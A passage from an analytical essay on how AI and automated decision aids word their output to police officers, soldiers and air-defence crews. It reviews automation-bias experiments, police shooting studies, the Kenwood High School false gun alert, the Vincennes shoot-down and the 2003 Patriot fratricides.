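The 25 extra missed threats are the serious objection. Each is an armed person whom the officer would have shot if the aid had not intervened, and some of those people would kill an officer or a bystander. The officer can reverse a decision to hold fire only if he survives. A soldier faces the same danger if an enemy has captured a friendly transponder. In a close encounter, a false "hold fire" may therefore be as irreversible as a false "fire", though many armed people would never have fired.

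The commands also protect different people. A pilot who obeys TCAS protects himself and his passengers, yet crews fully followed only 55 per cent of the commands in the European data. An officer who obeys "hold fire" while he thinks he sees a gun risks his own life to protect a stranger, so he may well refuse.

If a department let officers ignore "hold fire" when they see a gun, the exception would cover many of the shootings that the command is meant to prevent, because an officer who mistakes a phone for a gun also believes he sees one. The command would then mainly help officers who are unsure what they are looking at. That might still prevent a fair number of deaths, and the rule would be much easier to defend to officers than one that orders them to trust a camera over their own eyes when their lives are at stake.

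The wording of "hold fire" has a flaw similar to that of "adjust vertical speed". An officer who misses the first word amid shouting or traffic noise hears "fire", the opposite command. "Phone" or "friend" would avoid that danger and give him something he could check.

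## How often people follow bad advice and reject good advice

Several experiments have tested a milder version of the conflict an officer faces when an aid tells him to "hold fire" but he thinks he sees a gun. Participants identify a target, an aid contradicts them, and they can change their answer. In the published results, people give way to the aid in between 4 per cent and two thirds of trials. Much of that range comes from differences in the denominators the researchers used, so the percentages are hard to interpret without them.

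### Random advice about whom to kill

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), 558 people played drone operators, 135 of them students in a laboratory and 423 adults online. In each of 12 trials, participants saw eight aerial photographs for 0.65 seconds each, four marked with a tick for enemies and four with a tilde for civilians. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to recall which symbol it had carried. A robot gave its assessment, and participants answered again before choosing whether to fire a missile.

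In its introduction, the robot warned participants that it could be wrong and left the decision to them. It actually analysed nothing and disagreed with them on half the trials, whether or not they were right.

| Result | Students | Online adults |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Reversed their decision on whether to kill when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
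| Identifications correct before advice | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Identifications correct after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

People almost never changed their answer when the robot agreed with them. It disagreed only half the time, so accuracy over the whole session fell by about half the drop shown in the table, or roughly 9 points for the students and 12 for the online adults.

The online adults ended up doing worse than a coin toss after a disagreement, which looks odd for random advice. The reason is that a robot contradicting a correct answer must be wrong, and most of the answers it contradicted were correct. Suppose the aid is right with probability a and the person with probability p, there are only two possible answers, and the two make their mistakes independently. When they disagree, the probability that the aid is right is

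a(1 − p)/[a(1 − p) + (1 − a)p]

By this formula, a random robot is right in 28 per cent of its disagreements with a student who is right 72 per cent of the time. The officer in the earlier examples classifies 84 per cent of people correctly and his aid 90 per cent, but by the same formula the aid is right in only 63 per cent of their disagreements.

Holbrook and colleagues call the result overtrust and suggest that participants might have worked out that the robot was faulty. That seems a lot to expect, because nobody told them which answers were correct, and a good aid would also have disagreed with them often. An aid that is right 90 per cent of the time would contradict a person who is right 70 per cent of the time on about a third of trials, and in roughly one session in five it would do so six times or more. The online adults believed the robot was better at the task than they were,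 and given that belief, it was reasonable to change their answers. Their mistake was the belief itself, which they had formed before seeing any evidence. A police officer issued with an untested camera system could easily start with the same belief.

People who kept their first answer despite contrary advice had been more confident in it than those who changed it (about 66 out of 100, compared with 49). Participants also switched from "enemy" to "civilian" more readily than the reverse, so bad advice dissuaded them from killing more easily than it persuaded them to kill. This is mildly encouraging for using "hold fire" as a command, but unlike an officer, these participants risked nothing by holding fire.

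The robot's advice was mostly descriptive, such as a statement that the image had contained an enemy symbol. One version gave its verdict only in a text box, as a decision aid might, and people still changed their identification in 65 per cent of disagreements. Status information alone was therefore enough to reverse decisions about killing. No version said "fire", so the experiment cannot show how much more effect a command would have had.

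### Friend or enemy in seven seconds

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) added a time limit. Their 9,000 participants, from nine countries including the United States, China and Russia, learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by their features. After five practice rounds with feedback, they identified ten aircraft in partly hidden images, with 10 or 7 seconds for each. In most rounds, they then read an identification from an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could change their own answer. The advice was right about half the time.

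People switched answers in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. The advice was right half the time, so it contradicted about half of all answers. If people almost never switched when the aid agreed with them, they switched in about 46 per cent of disagreements, which is much closer to Holbrook's result than 23 per cent is.

The main finding was that the rate at which people switched to the AI's answer rose and then fell with their knowledge and experience of AI. It was 20 per cent among people with the least, 25 per cent at its peak among those with somewhat more, and 16 per cent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a little knowledge making people overconfident. But a switch can correct a mistake as well as create one, so a lower rate isn't necessarily better. The fall also depends on relatively few people, since three quarters of participants scored below about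 0.31 on an index that ran up to 0.86. Better evidence that knowledge helps comes from the participants who had done badly in practice. The share of their switches that fixed an error rather than causing one rose with their knowledge and experience of AI, from about half to nearly 70 per cent.

The average participant identified 2.65 of the five practice aircraft correctly, close to the 2.5 expected from guessing. A person who is guessing loses nothing by following advice that is right half the time, so much of the switching may be weak evidence of trust in machines.

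### What the West Point percentages measure

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university. Cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of trials, and the civilians did so in 9.0 per cent. The reported rates of rejecting correct advice were almost identical, at 44.4 per cent for the cadets and 45.1 per cent for the civilians.

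All four figures are shares of all trials with AI advice in the five easier rounds, whether the advice was right or wrong. The paper's count of 516 such trials confirms this, since five rounds for each of 236 cadets, with AI advice in four ninths of them, makes about 524. Cadets could switch to a wrong answer on the AI's advice only in the half of these trials where the advice was wrong, and only if their first answer was right, because those who were already wrong agreed with the aid.

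| Trials counted | Cadets who switched to the wrong answer | Civilians who switched to the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| All easier trials with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Only those with wrong advice | about 8% | about 18% |
| Only those with wrong advice and a correct first answer | about 10% | about 35% |

The middle row assumes that exactly half the advice was wrong, and its figures are close to the 8.3 and 18.2 per cent that Kahn and colleagues get from a statistical model of the wrong-advice trials. The bottom row is a rougher estimate. It assumes that first answers were as accurate as during practice, when cadets got 77 per cent right and civilians 52 per cent. The cadets did better on every measure, and by a wider margin on the better measures.

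The rejection figures fail the same check. The paper counts 229 trials on which cadets "rejected" correct advice, but only about 258 trials had correct advice, so cadets would have turned it down almost nine times in ten. If 77 per cent of their first answers were right, only about 60 of those 258 were wrong. On most of the 229 trials, then, the cadet must have already given the right answer, seen that the aid agreed, and kept it.

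The 44.4 per cent therefore doesn't measure the rate of algorithm aversion, and it can't support the paper's conclusion that people reject good advice more often than they accept bad advice. The matching figures for cadets and civilians also don't show that the two groups are equally averse. Cadets' first answers were right more often, so more of their agreement with the AI was probably counted as rejection, which could hide lower aversion among cadets. The published counts aren't detailed enough to calculate the true rate. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), a study of advice from several AIs at once, avoids this problem by judging whether reliance was appropriate only when the person's first answer disagreed with the AI.

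It is also unclear why the cadets resisted wrong advice better. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, AI knowledge, trust in AI, age and sex. Military training might explain it, but so might the academy's selection of students or the three years between the surveys. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they can't prove the effect of training.

Cadets switched in 8.5 per cent of trials when they read that the aid had "undergone extensive testing and training" and in 4.6 per cent when they read that it was still being tested, while the civilians' rate hardly changed. Paying attention to such descriptions is sensible, which supports giving officers honest reliability statements. In the experiment, however, the description was unrelated to the aid's accuracy, so cadets who trusted the "tested" aid did not get better advice. If a manufacturer exaggerated an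 aid's reliability, the officers who paid most attention to the description would be misled most.

### How much good advice people refuse

A face-matching experiment gives a more usable estimate of algorithm aversion, although it involved no weapons. Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, asked 129 people whether two photographs showed the same person. The photographs disappeared after 2, 5 or 10 seconds. Participants answered, read the decision of a simulated face-recognition system, then answered again. They knew the system was right 92.3 per cent of the time.

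The system's verdicts raised participants' accuracy from 65 to 79 per cent, but accepting every verdict would have raised it to 92 per cent. The published counts imply that when a participant was wrong and the system correctly disagreed, the participant kept the wrong answer about half the time. Participants switched from a correct answer to the system's wrong one on 138 trials, and kept a wrong answer despite correct advice roughly ten times as often.

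Because the aid was so accurate, rejecting its good advice did far more harm than following its bad advice, and wording that made people more compliant would probably have helped them. Neither this experiment nor the target-identification experiments compared a description with a recommendation or a command, so they did not test this.

Whether participants switched to the system's answer seems to have depended on how sure they were of their own. Those who had only guessed switched on 30 per cent of trials when the system was right and 33 per cent when it was wrong. Among those who had felt certain, the rate was about 7 per cent in both cases. Participants showed little sign of knowing when the system was wrong. An officer trying to identify a dark object at night is much more like the participants who guessed.

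### Time before the advice and time after it

People are less sure of what they saw when they have less time to look, which ought to make them rely more on the aid. In the face-matching task, they did so slightly more, changing their answers on 17.7 per cent of trials after a two-second look and 14.8 per cent after ten seconds. Part of the increase arose because their first answers were worse after the shorter look, so the system had more errors to correct.

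It is less clear whether hurry also makes people accept more of an aid's mistakes. On trials where the face-recognition system was wrong, people's accuracy fell 44 per cent from its starting level after a two-second look and 31 per cent after a ten-second look. The difference was not statistically significant, but each person saw only two such trials at each speed, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect.

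*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern among experts. Twenty-eight pathology specialists estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and two weeks later with an AI's estimate. Wrong AI advice overturned initially correct assessments at a rate of about 7 per cent, though some of these reversals may be ordinary inconsistency between the two readings. A time limit did not make reversals more frequent, but it made the specialists rely more on the AI and left the resulting estimates further from the truth.

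Earlier findings conflict, and researchers disagree about what some of them mean. In a luggage-screening experiment by Rieger and Manzey, people had either 4.5 or 9 seconds to inspect an X-ray. Rosbach and colleagues cite it as evidence that people rely less on aids when time is short. *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2025) cites the same experiment as a sign of over-reliance. It also describes a study by Tatasciore and Loft in which people assigning unmanned vehicles to missions caught fewer of the aid's errors with 12 seconds than with 25.

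Having more time after the advice seems to have the opposite effect. In *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023) found that people were more likely to follow an AI's suggestion when they had longer to make the final decision. The effect of having longer to look before the suggestion appeared depended on the task.

The officer in the car park has little time to look at the hand or to reconsider after the message. A brief glimpse should make him easier to sway, but without time to reconsider, he may finish what he had started to do. Nobody has measured which effect is stronger at half a second. The face-matching task limited only how long the photographs stayed on screen, and Holbrook and colleagues let people consider the final photograph for as long as they liked.

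Salatino and colleagues tested people and time limits closer to those in split-second lethal-force settings. They gave 36 cadets and officers at Belgium's Royal Military Academy either 4 or 15 seconds to decide whether to launch a drone strike, with and without AI advice. They reported that neither the time limit nor the AI affected how often participants attacked, but they did not report how often participants followed the advice. Participants felt less responsible with the AI (69 versus 75 on a scale from −100 to 100) and slightly less responsible when they had only 4 seconds. The researchers interpret the effect of the shorter time limit as support for the idea that time pressure leads to over-reliance, but people can feel less responsible for a decision without having deferred to the AI.

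Most of these experiments also asked for an answer before showing the advice, whereas an officer may hear "handgun" before he has formed any view. Holbrook and colleagues suggest a period of deliberation before advice as a safeguard, and committing to an answer first probably does protect people somewhat. If so, the experiments understate how far an officer would follow the aid. But contradicting someone and immediately repeating the question is a fairly strong hint that he should change his mind, which would make the experiments overstate it.

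Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, compared showing people an AI's advice from the start with showing it only after they had answered. Under time pressure, people who saw the advice from the start were significantly faster. Over-reliance on the later advice rose marginally under time pressure. Asking an officer to make up his own mind first would therefore take time he doesn't have, and might do little to protect him from bad advice.

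### Track record, workload and skill

Rovira and colleagues' targeting experiment hinted that people stop checking an aid that is usually right. In support of this, a review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people made more automation-bias errors with aids that were always highly accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied. People may also need an aid's reliability to stay stable if they are to learn from its record. In *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, which used a shape-sorting task, a valid cue helped people most when the task was hard, but the benefit was less apparent when reliable and unreliable aids alternated at random. An officer whose camera works well by day and badly in the rain faces a similar change in reliability.

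People use automation more under heavy workload, provided that they remember it is there. In *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, an older experiment by Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues, 16 people matched missiles to missions. In one version, new orders reversed the priorities with 90 seconds left. The odds that participants used the automated planner doubled, and overall performance held up. But several said afterwards that they should have used the planner and had been under too much pressure to think clearly. A message in an earpiece avoids that problem, because the officer doesn't have to remember to ask for it.

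Skill at the task gives some protection against relying too much on the AI. Pathologists relied less on it if they had more professional experience or were more confident in their unaided assessments. In the nine-country survey, people who got every practice aircraft right switched to the AI's answer 18 per cent of the time, compared with more than 25 per cent for those who got none right. But among the cadets and their civilian counterparts, neither practice scores nor AI knowledge predicted who would follow wrong advice.

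Skill may help least when the advice concerns values. *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) studied 62 US military cadets who had worked for three months with either a robot or a human adviser. The cadets then had to trade soldiers' lives against civilians' in an imaginary war. When the adviser recommended minimising total deaths, which meant sacrificing the civilians, 30 of the 62 changed their answer, and robot and human advisers were about equally persuasive. When the adviser then recommended the reverse, 28 of those 30 changed again.

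No cadet was in a hurry, and some might have changed their answer simply because the researchers asked again. Still, a "fire" command rests on a similar value judgement about how bad it is to fire wrongly compared with wrongly holding fire. Cadets have nothing to check such a judgement against, whereas they can check an aircraft's wings against a guide.

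## Police: dispatch messages, gun-detection alerts and the officer's decision

Most people in those experiments had at least a few seconds to decide. A police officer facing a gun may have less than half a second, which is too short for most messages to reach him. An aid can therefore help or harm his decision mainly before the suspect moves.

### How long an officer has

In *Reasonableness and Reaction Time* (2011), Blair, Pollock and colleagues measured how much time an officer has to respond, using 24 men, most of them experienced officers from tactical police units. Each officer started with his pistol aimed at a "suspect", usually a criminal justice student, about three metres away. He ordered the suspect to drop a gun held either at their side or against their own head. One suspect in five was told to surrender. The others tried to shoot the officer at a moment of their choosing, and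 both sides fired wax bullets.

Suspects fired an average of 0.38 seconds after their hand first moved, and officers fired 0.39 seconds after the same movement. In the 159 exchanges the researchers could time, the officer fired first in 39 per cent, the suspect fired first in 49 per cent, and both fired at once in 12 per cent. Even when the officer was faster, he led by less than 0.2 seconds, so the suspect would probably still have fired. The conditions favoured the officers, who worked in well-lit rooms, faced one person standing still and knew there would be a gun. The researchers also left out 23 exchanges in which the suspect fired before the officer had finished his first order.

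These times leave an aid almost no chance to help. In an earlier experiment that Blair and colleagues cite, officers took 0.31 seconds to shoot when a light came on. An aid that flashed a light to mean "fire" would have about 0.07 seconds to detect the suspect's movement for the officer to shoot as fast as the average suspect. A voice would be slower. At 150 words a minute, "fire" lasts 0.4 seconds, so the suspect would shoot before the word ended, even if it began the instant his hand moved. "Phone" or "hold fire" would also come too late for an officer who was already reacting. The officer might not even hear the words. Blair and colleagues cite interviews about 113 police shootings in which 82 per cent of officers reported that sounds had seemed muted.

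This weakens the main argument for commands in police work, that they save time at the last moment. Blair's officers would also have learned nothing new from a gun detector, because they could already see the gun. They didn't know whether the suspect would use it, and no camera could have shown them that. The man in the car park has to draw first, so the officer has a little longer, but the camera can't identify the object until it is out of the jacket.

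### What the dispatcher said

An earlier message can change the outcome a great deal. Paul Taylor, a criminologist and former police officer, tested this with 306 serving officers in *Dispatch Priming and the Police Decision to Use Deadly Force* (2019). The officers carried laser guns and responded to a scene on a large screen. They first heard a recorded call describing a possible trespasser. Taylor randomly assigned some officers to hear an update that the man "appeared to be holding a gun", others to hear that he "appeared to be talking on a cellphone", and the rest to hear no update. All the officers then met a man who matched the description and quickly pulled something from his pocket.

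The university's summary, *Police shootings linked to inaccurate dispatch information* (2020), gives the results for officers who saw him draw a phone.

| Update from the dispatcher | Officers who shot the man with the phone |
|---|---|
| He appeared to be holding a gun | 62% |
| None | 28% |
| He appeared to be talking on a phone | 6% |

The dispatcher gave both updates as status information and hedged them with "appeared to be", but the false report of a gun more than doubled the share of officers who shot an unarmed man. Descriptive wording can therefore be dangerous when it is wrong, and "possible handgun" has no obvious advantage over "appeared to be". A false "armed" message had a smaller effect on the officers in Johnson's shooting game, perhaps because they knew the messages were sometimes wrong.

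Taylor attributes the result to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for signs that fit a first impression and disregard others. He rejects the idea that officers always put their own safety first when in doubt, and the 6 per cent figure supports his view. In an interview for Forensic's *Incorrect Dispatch Information Linked to Deadly Force*, he said that advance information about a weapon would have this effect "regardless of the source". That is a reasonable prediction for AI alerts, but the officers he studied heard a human dispatcher and might trust a machine more or less.

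If officers did react to a machine in the same way, its value would depend heavily on whether it reported phones as well as guns. Suppose an aid mistakes 10 per cent of phones for guns and correctly identifies the rest. On Taylor's figures, officers would shoot about 12 per cent of the men with phones, compared with 28 per cent without an update. If the same aid sent no message when it detected a phone, they would shoot about 31 per cent.

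In this calculation, the benefit comes from reporting "phone", and a detector that reports only guns does slight harm. But the calculation covers only men with phones, so it leaves out any threats that officers might miss without such a detector. It also leaves out possible earlier benefits, such as bringing police to a real gunman sooner or letting them approach from behind cover. Nor does it count the harm from a false "phone" report, which might lead an officer not to shoot a gunman, or to shoot him a fraction of a second later. Blair's results show how dangerous even that short delay can be.

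### Changing the tactics instead of the words

In his next experiment, which the public radio station KUNM described in 2020, Taylor kept the false message and varied how officers held their guns. He tested 313 officers from Colorado, New York and Connecticut in a similar scene, in which the dispatcher reported an apparent gun and the man drew a phone. Of the officers who pointed their guns at the man, 64 per cent shot him, compared with 30 per cent of those who held the muzzle lower, at about navel height. The lower figure is close to the 28 per cent in the first experiment who shot without hearing any update.

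Extra time to look helped more here than expected from the earlier diffusion calculation for advice that changes how a person sees the object. A department can also adopt the tactic without knowing which messages are false. Correcting a false message would help as much only if someone noticed the mistake before the officer arrived.

The lower position slowed officers by 0.11 seconds. Taylor called this "almost an insignificant amount of time", but it would matter against Blair's suspects. The gap between the officer's shot and the suspect's averaged 0.01 seconds, with a standard deviation of 0.11. If those gaps follow a bell curve, an extra 0.11 seconds would cut the share of exchanges in which the officer fires first from a little under half to about one in seven.

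It is less clear how much that matters, because firing a tenth of a second sooner rarely stops the other person from firing. Blair and colleagues advise officers to keep their distance and use cover, which would protect them whoever shoots first. Lowering the muzzle looks like a good trade for an officer who has cover, but one without it, three metres from someone already holding a gun, has a fair reason to refuse to lower the gun. Taylor's scenes also lacked the distractions of a real call.

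### What police aids put out

Most AI aids for police send their output to somebody other than the officer with the gun. Omnilert, a Virginia company, sells software that searches security camera footage for objects resembling firearms, and says more than 600 schools have it. Matthews (2026), in *What is Omnilalert?*, explains that detections above a set threshold go first to the company's monitoring staff, who can forward them to school security. An alert may include video, an enlarged picture of the suspected weapon and its current status in the review process. School officials then decide whether to involve the police, although the system can also notify designated police staff.

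Live face recognition gives officers a different kind of status information, about who a person may be. London's Metropolitan Police use cameras that compare passing faces with a watch list, and nearby officers receive possible matches and decide whether to approach. Police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing face recognition on body-worn cameras in December 2025, but the officers wearing them did not receive matches on the street. A match might still affect the officer as the word "armed" did in Taylor's experiment if the officer learned that the person was wanted for a violent crime.

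None of these systems issues an instruction to shoot. They can also fail to detect a gun. A student injured in a fatal shooting at Antioch High School in Nashville in January 2025 is suing Omnilert, alleging that its system was running but failed to identify the handgun. No court has ruled on that claim yet.

### Nineteen minutes at Kenwood High School

Other people handle these alerts first, so the officer may not get the wording the designers chose. This happened on 20 October 2025 at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives the official times.

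| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert issues an alert for review |
| 7:05 to 7:06 p.m. | Two school safety officials and a police representative review the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct |
| 7:23 p.m. | The first patrol officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

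The person was Taki Allen, a 16-year-old who had been eating Doritos with three friends after football practice. The students sued in November 2026. *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun* (Simpson, 2026) summarises their account, in which eight officers ran towards them, several with guns drawn, then handcuffed and searched all four. "It's the Omnilert," one officer said when they found no weapon. Another thanked the students for not running away.

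Allen had put the empty bag in his pocket before the police arrived, according to The Independent's *Student handcuffed after Doritos bag mistaken for gun by AI security system*. If he had pulled it out quickly, the officers would have faced much the same scene as Taylor's, after receiving much the same message.

The Baltimore Banner reported the findings of an investigation by Maryland's inspector general for education. The position and angle of Allen's hand, not just the bag, had triggered the alert. Fifteen people received it, five from the school system and ten from the police. The principal opened it as a text message, followed a link to the video and enlarged the image. Zooming in on a phone could cause a user to overlook the text announcing the cancellation. The principal noticed the cancellation only after speaking to police who had already cleared the grounds.

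The reviewers did their job within two minutes, but the cancellation and the picture reached the principal separately. One fix, similar to the combined symbols in the Canadian combat-identification project, would be to print "cancelled" across the picture, so that the word stayed visible when someone zoomed in and appeared on any copy made after the cancellation. According to *Omnilert*, from the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, the students' lawyers allege that the principal sent the school's officer a screenshot of the original alert.

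The alert's uncertainty was also lost before it reached the patrol officers. According to the lawsuit, the software gave a 90 per cent probability of a firearm. The principal later described an alert that someone "may have had a weapon". The patrol officers were answering a report of "a suspicious person with a weapon", without a probability or the word "may". It isn't clear who left out the uncertainty, because the county's timeline summarises the calls instead of quoting them. But everyone who passed the message on had a reason to shorten it, and words like "possible" are easy to leave out.

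Passing on the 90 per cent score might not have helped. Matthews reports the inspector general's finding that monitoring filtered out 96 per cent of the objects that the software first flagged. Of the alerts that then reached the school system over two years, fewer than 1 per cent required anyone to notify the police, which is fewer than 4 in every 10,000 initial detections. Not all the other alerts were mistakes, because some showed replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look. The figures also cover alerts with every score, so they don't show that 90 per cent was wrong for this one. But they give an officer good reason not to read the score as a 90 per cent chance of meeting a gunman.

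Omnilert and the school system both said the technology had worked as intended, since it raised an alert for people to check. That defence is partly right, although Omnilert's own monitoring staff had checked the alert and forwarded it. Both also treated the alert as the end of the aid's role. According to the school system, principals receive alerts only "for awareness purposes", but it is hard to see a picture of an apparent gun and not act on it. At this stage, a directive message such as "Cancelled. Do not call police" might have worked better. The principal had minutes to read it and could have phoned the safety office with any doubts, and the instruction would not have told anyone to use force.

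The inspector general recommended reviewing how many people receive alerts, having staff view them in the same app, and training staff twice a year. The Lawyers' Committee wants dispatchers to check an alert's status before sending officers, and to tell those officers when a call began with an AI alert. The status check would probably have prevented the stop. Telling officers about the AI alert would help less, because they learn little from that unless they also know how rarely such alerts turn out to involve a threat.

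### How a court might treat the message

If an officer shoots someone after a false alert, US courts judge the shooting under the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable seizures. In *Tennessee v. Garner* (1985), the Supreme Court treated a police shooting as a seizure and ruled out shooting a fleeing suspect who poses no danger to others. *Graham v. Connor* (1989) set the general test, which is whether the force was "objectively reasonable" from the viewpoint of a reasonable officer on the scene, without hindsight. Courts consider how serious the suspected crime was, whether the person posed an immediate threat, and whether he was resisting or fleeing. Because they also allow for split-second judgements, an officer's mistaken belief that a phone is a gun can be reasonable. Departments may set stricter rules.

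Blair and colleagues apply their results to an officer three metres from someone who has twice refused to drop a lowered gun. They think shooting would be legally reasonable, though they reject a policy of shooting everyone who has a gun and does not comply. Their experiment supports the claim that waiting is dangerous if the person intends to shoot. It can't show how often such people intend to shoot, because the researchers told four in five suspects to try to shoot.

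Under this test, an AI message would count as one of the facts the officer knew. "Possible handgun" would help an officer explain why he mistook a phone for a gun, and his lawyers could cite Taylor's 62 per cent as evidence that ordinary officers make the same mistake. The other side could reply that a reasonable officer considers how reliable his source is. In *Florida v. J.L.* (2000), the Supreme Court held that an anonymous tip about a young man carrying a gun did not, by itself, justify stopping and searching him. Unlike an anonymous caller, a camera system has a track record that a court can examine. Omnilert's record in Baltimore County might hurt the officer's case if his department had told him about it.

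A "fire" message would be harder for a court to use because it doesn't describe what the man was holding or doing. Judges would have to find out what the system had detected and what cut-off the designers had chosen. An officer could argue that his training required him to obey, but that would shift attention to the people who wrote the training and would have no bearing on how dangerous the man was. A saved "phone" or "hold fire" message could be powerful evidence against an officer who shot anyway, so officers might follow such messages even when they could see a gun.

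*Barnes v. Felix* (2025) widened the period that some courts consider when judging an officer's use of force. An officer near Houston had stopped a driver over unpaid tolls. When the car began to move, the officer jumped onto its doorsill and fired about two seconds later. The lower courts looked only at those two seconds. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected that approach and required courts to consider all the relevant circumstances, including earlier events. It did not decide whether an officer's own part in creating the danger counts against him.

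For AI alerts, the earlier events could include what the officer heard on the way, whether he asked if anyone had confirmed the alert, and whether he had time to take cover. An officer who knew about a cancellation and ignored it would be in a much weaker position than one who never received it. Courts judge officers on what they knew, so if a cancellation never reaches the officer, the people and institutions that failed to pass it on face most of the legal risk. The Kenwood students are suing Omnilert, the county and the school board as well as individual officials. An officer may also avoid damages through qualified immunity, which applies unless earlier law had clearly established that his conduct was unlawful. Because the technology is so new, plaintiffs have few earlier cases to cite.

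## Air defence and military targeting

An air-defence crew usually has a minute or more to decide, which is long enough to read a display and sometimes to compare it with another. Even with that much time, crews have shot down aircraft they should have spared. One crew did so in 1988 despite contrary evidence from its own combat system, and two American missile batteries did so in 2003 after their system classified friendly aircraft as missiles.

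### The airliner that the crew thought was descending

On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's military also used. About seven minutes later the cruiser fired two missiles at the airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The captain had known of a possible air threat for less than four minutes.

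The US Navy's investigation, which Rear Admiral William Fogarty led, compared the recordings of the ship's Aegis combat system with what the crew remembered.

| | What Aegis recorded | What the crew believed |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | Climbing throughout | Descending towards the ship |
| Speed | About 380 knots | Faster, and increasing |
| Transponder | A civilian code | A code that Iranian F-14 fighters used |

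The belief about the transponder probably began when a sailor left his equipment aimed at Bandar Abbas and it picked up a military aircraft on the ground. Once someone had called the airliner an F-14, the crew took later information as confirmation. The investigators called this "scenario fulfilment", and it closely resembles what happened to Taylor's police officers after a false report of a gun.

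The displays made the mistake easier to make. The large screens in front of the captain showed the aircraft's position but not its altitude. Other crew members could read the altitude as a number on a smaller display, but they had to compare successive numbers to tell whether the aircraft was climbing. The system had also changed the aircraft's track number. One later theory is that someone looked up the old number, which by then belonged to an American aircraft that really was descending.

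Displaying the word "climbing" on the large screen would have contradicted the crew's account without slowing the decision, since there was plenty of time to read it. But this status information might still have failed to change the decision. Shortly before the launch, an officer called out that the aircraft was possibly commercial, and the captain raised a hand to acknowledge him. The officer's description was hedged but correct, and it came in time, yet the launch went ahead.

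This is one of the better historical arguments for directive language, because the crew would have found "recommend hold fire" harder to reconcile with their belief that an F-14 was attacking, and software would not have made the human error of remembering a climb as a descent. But the recommendation would have depended on which facts the designers counted. The airliner had left an airfield that Iran's military used, was heading towards a ship in combat and did not answer radio warnings. Rules that gave those facts enough weight could have produced "recommend engage" from accurate data.

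### Friendly aircraft that Patriot called missiles

By 2003 the crew of a Patriot battery spent much of its time supervising software. Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2005), in *The Human Side of Automation*, warn that such supervisors tend to lose track of the situation and let their skills decay. They say armies accept this risk because incoming missiles have become so fast that crews need automated help, and because in both Gulf wars Patriot successfully engaged ballistic missiles in a fully automatic mode while operators monitored it. But automation also led to what they call an unacceptable number of engagements against friendly forces, which they attribute to misclassified tracks.

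On 23 March 2003, a US Patriot missile battery near the Kuwaiti border detected a British Tornado returning to base. The Patriot system classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, so the crew believed it was heading for them. The Tornado's transponder was probably not working, and the battery had no contact with its headquarters. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both airmen. A British inquiry found that the US Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly and trust the system, and that if this crew had waited, the Tornado's changing flight path would probably have led the system to reclassify it.

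Ten days later another battery shot down an American F/A-18 over Iraq and killed its pilot. This time the screen showed a ballistic missile. According to Paul Scharre's book *Army of None*, a headquarters officer ordered the battery to bring its launchers to "ready", meaning that it should prepare. But the battery was in automatic mode, so the system fired once the launchers were ready.

The label "missile" did not show the crew who shot down the Tornado how little evidence supported it. "No transponder reply, flight path like a missile's" would have shown them what the software had measured, and a crew who knew that transponders fail might have taken more of the minute they had before firing. They might still have fired, because people who think a missile is seconds from killing them have good reason not to wait, and waiting could have been fatal if the label had been right.

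A probability would have helped only if it took account of how rare enemy missiles were. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later counted nine engagements of ballistic missiles in a period with 41,000 coalition flights. If Patriot had recognised every missile and mistaken just one flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would have produced about four false labels alongside nine correct ones, so 31 per cent of its "ballistic missile" labels would have been wrong. At one mistake per 1,000 flights, 82 per cent would have been wrong. Both error rates are hypothetical, but they show how a classifier that seems excellent can produce labels too unreliable to obey automatically.

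The two cases support different conclusions about directive language. A recommendation to hold fire might have kept the Vincennes crew from acting on their misreading. An order to fire would have made the error worse for the crew that shot down the Tornado, since they already trusted the classification too much. Both crews could have used a display that let them check the evidence at a glance, by showing whether the aircraft was climbing or descending and whether it had answered.

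In the F/A-18 case, better wording on the screen might have made no difference, because the battery was in automatic mode and nobody there decided to fire. Headquarters needed to word its order differently. An order to "prepare, do not fire" would have forced someone to notice the automatic mode.

### What Maven puts in front of its users

Targeting cells work from a map and a list of targets. In 2024, Bloomberg reported that the Maven Smart System's map put yellow boxes around potential targets and blue boxes around friendly forces and no-strike sites such as schools and hospitals. By the 2026 war with Iran, the system was also helping to "generate and prioritize" targets, according to Summers (2026) in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*.

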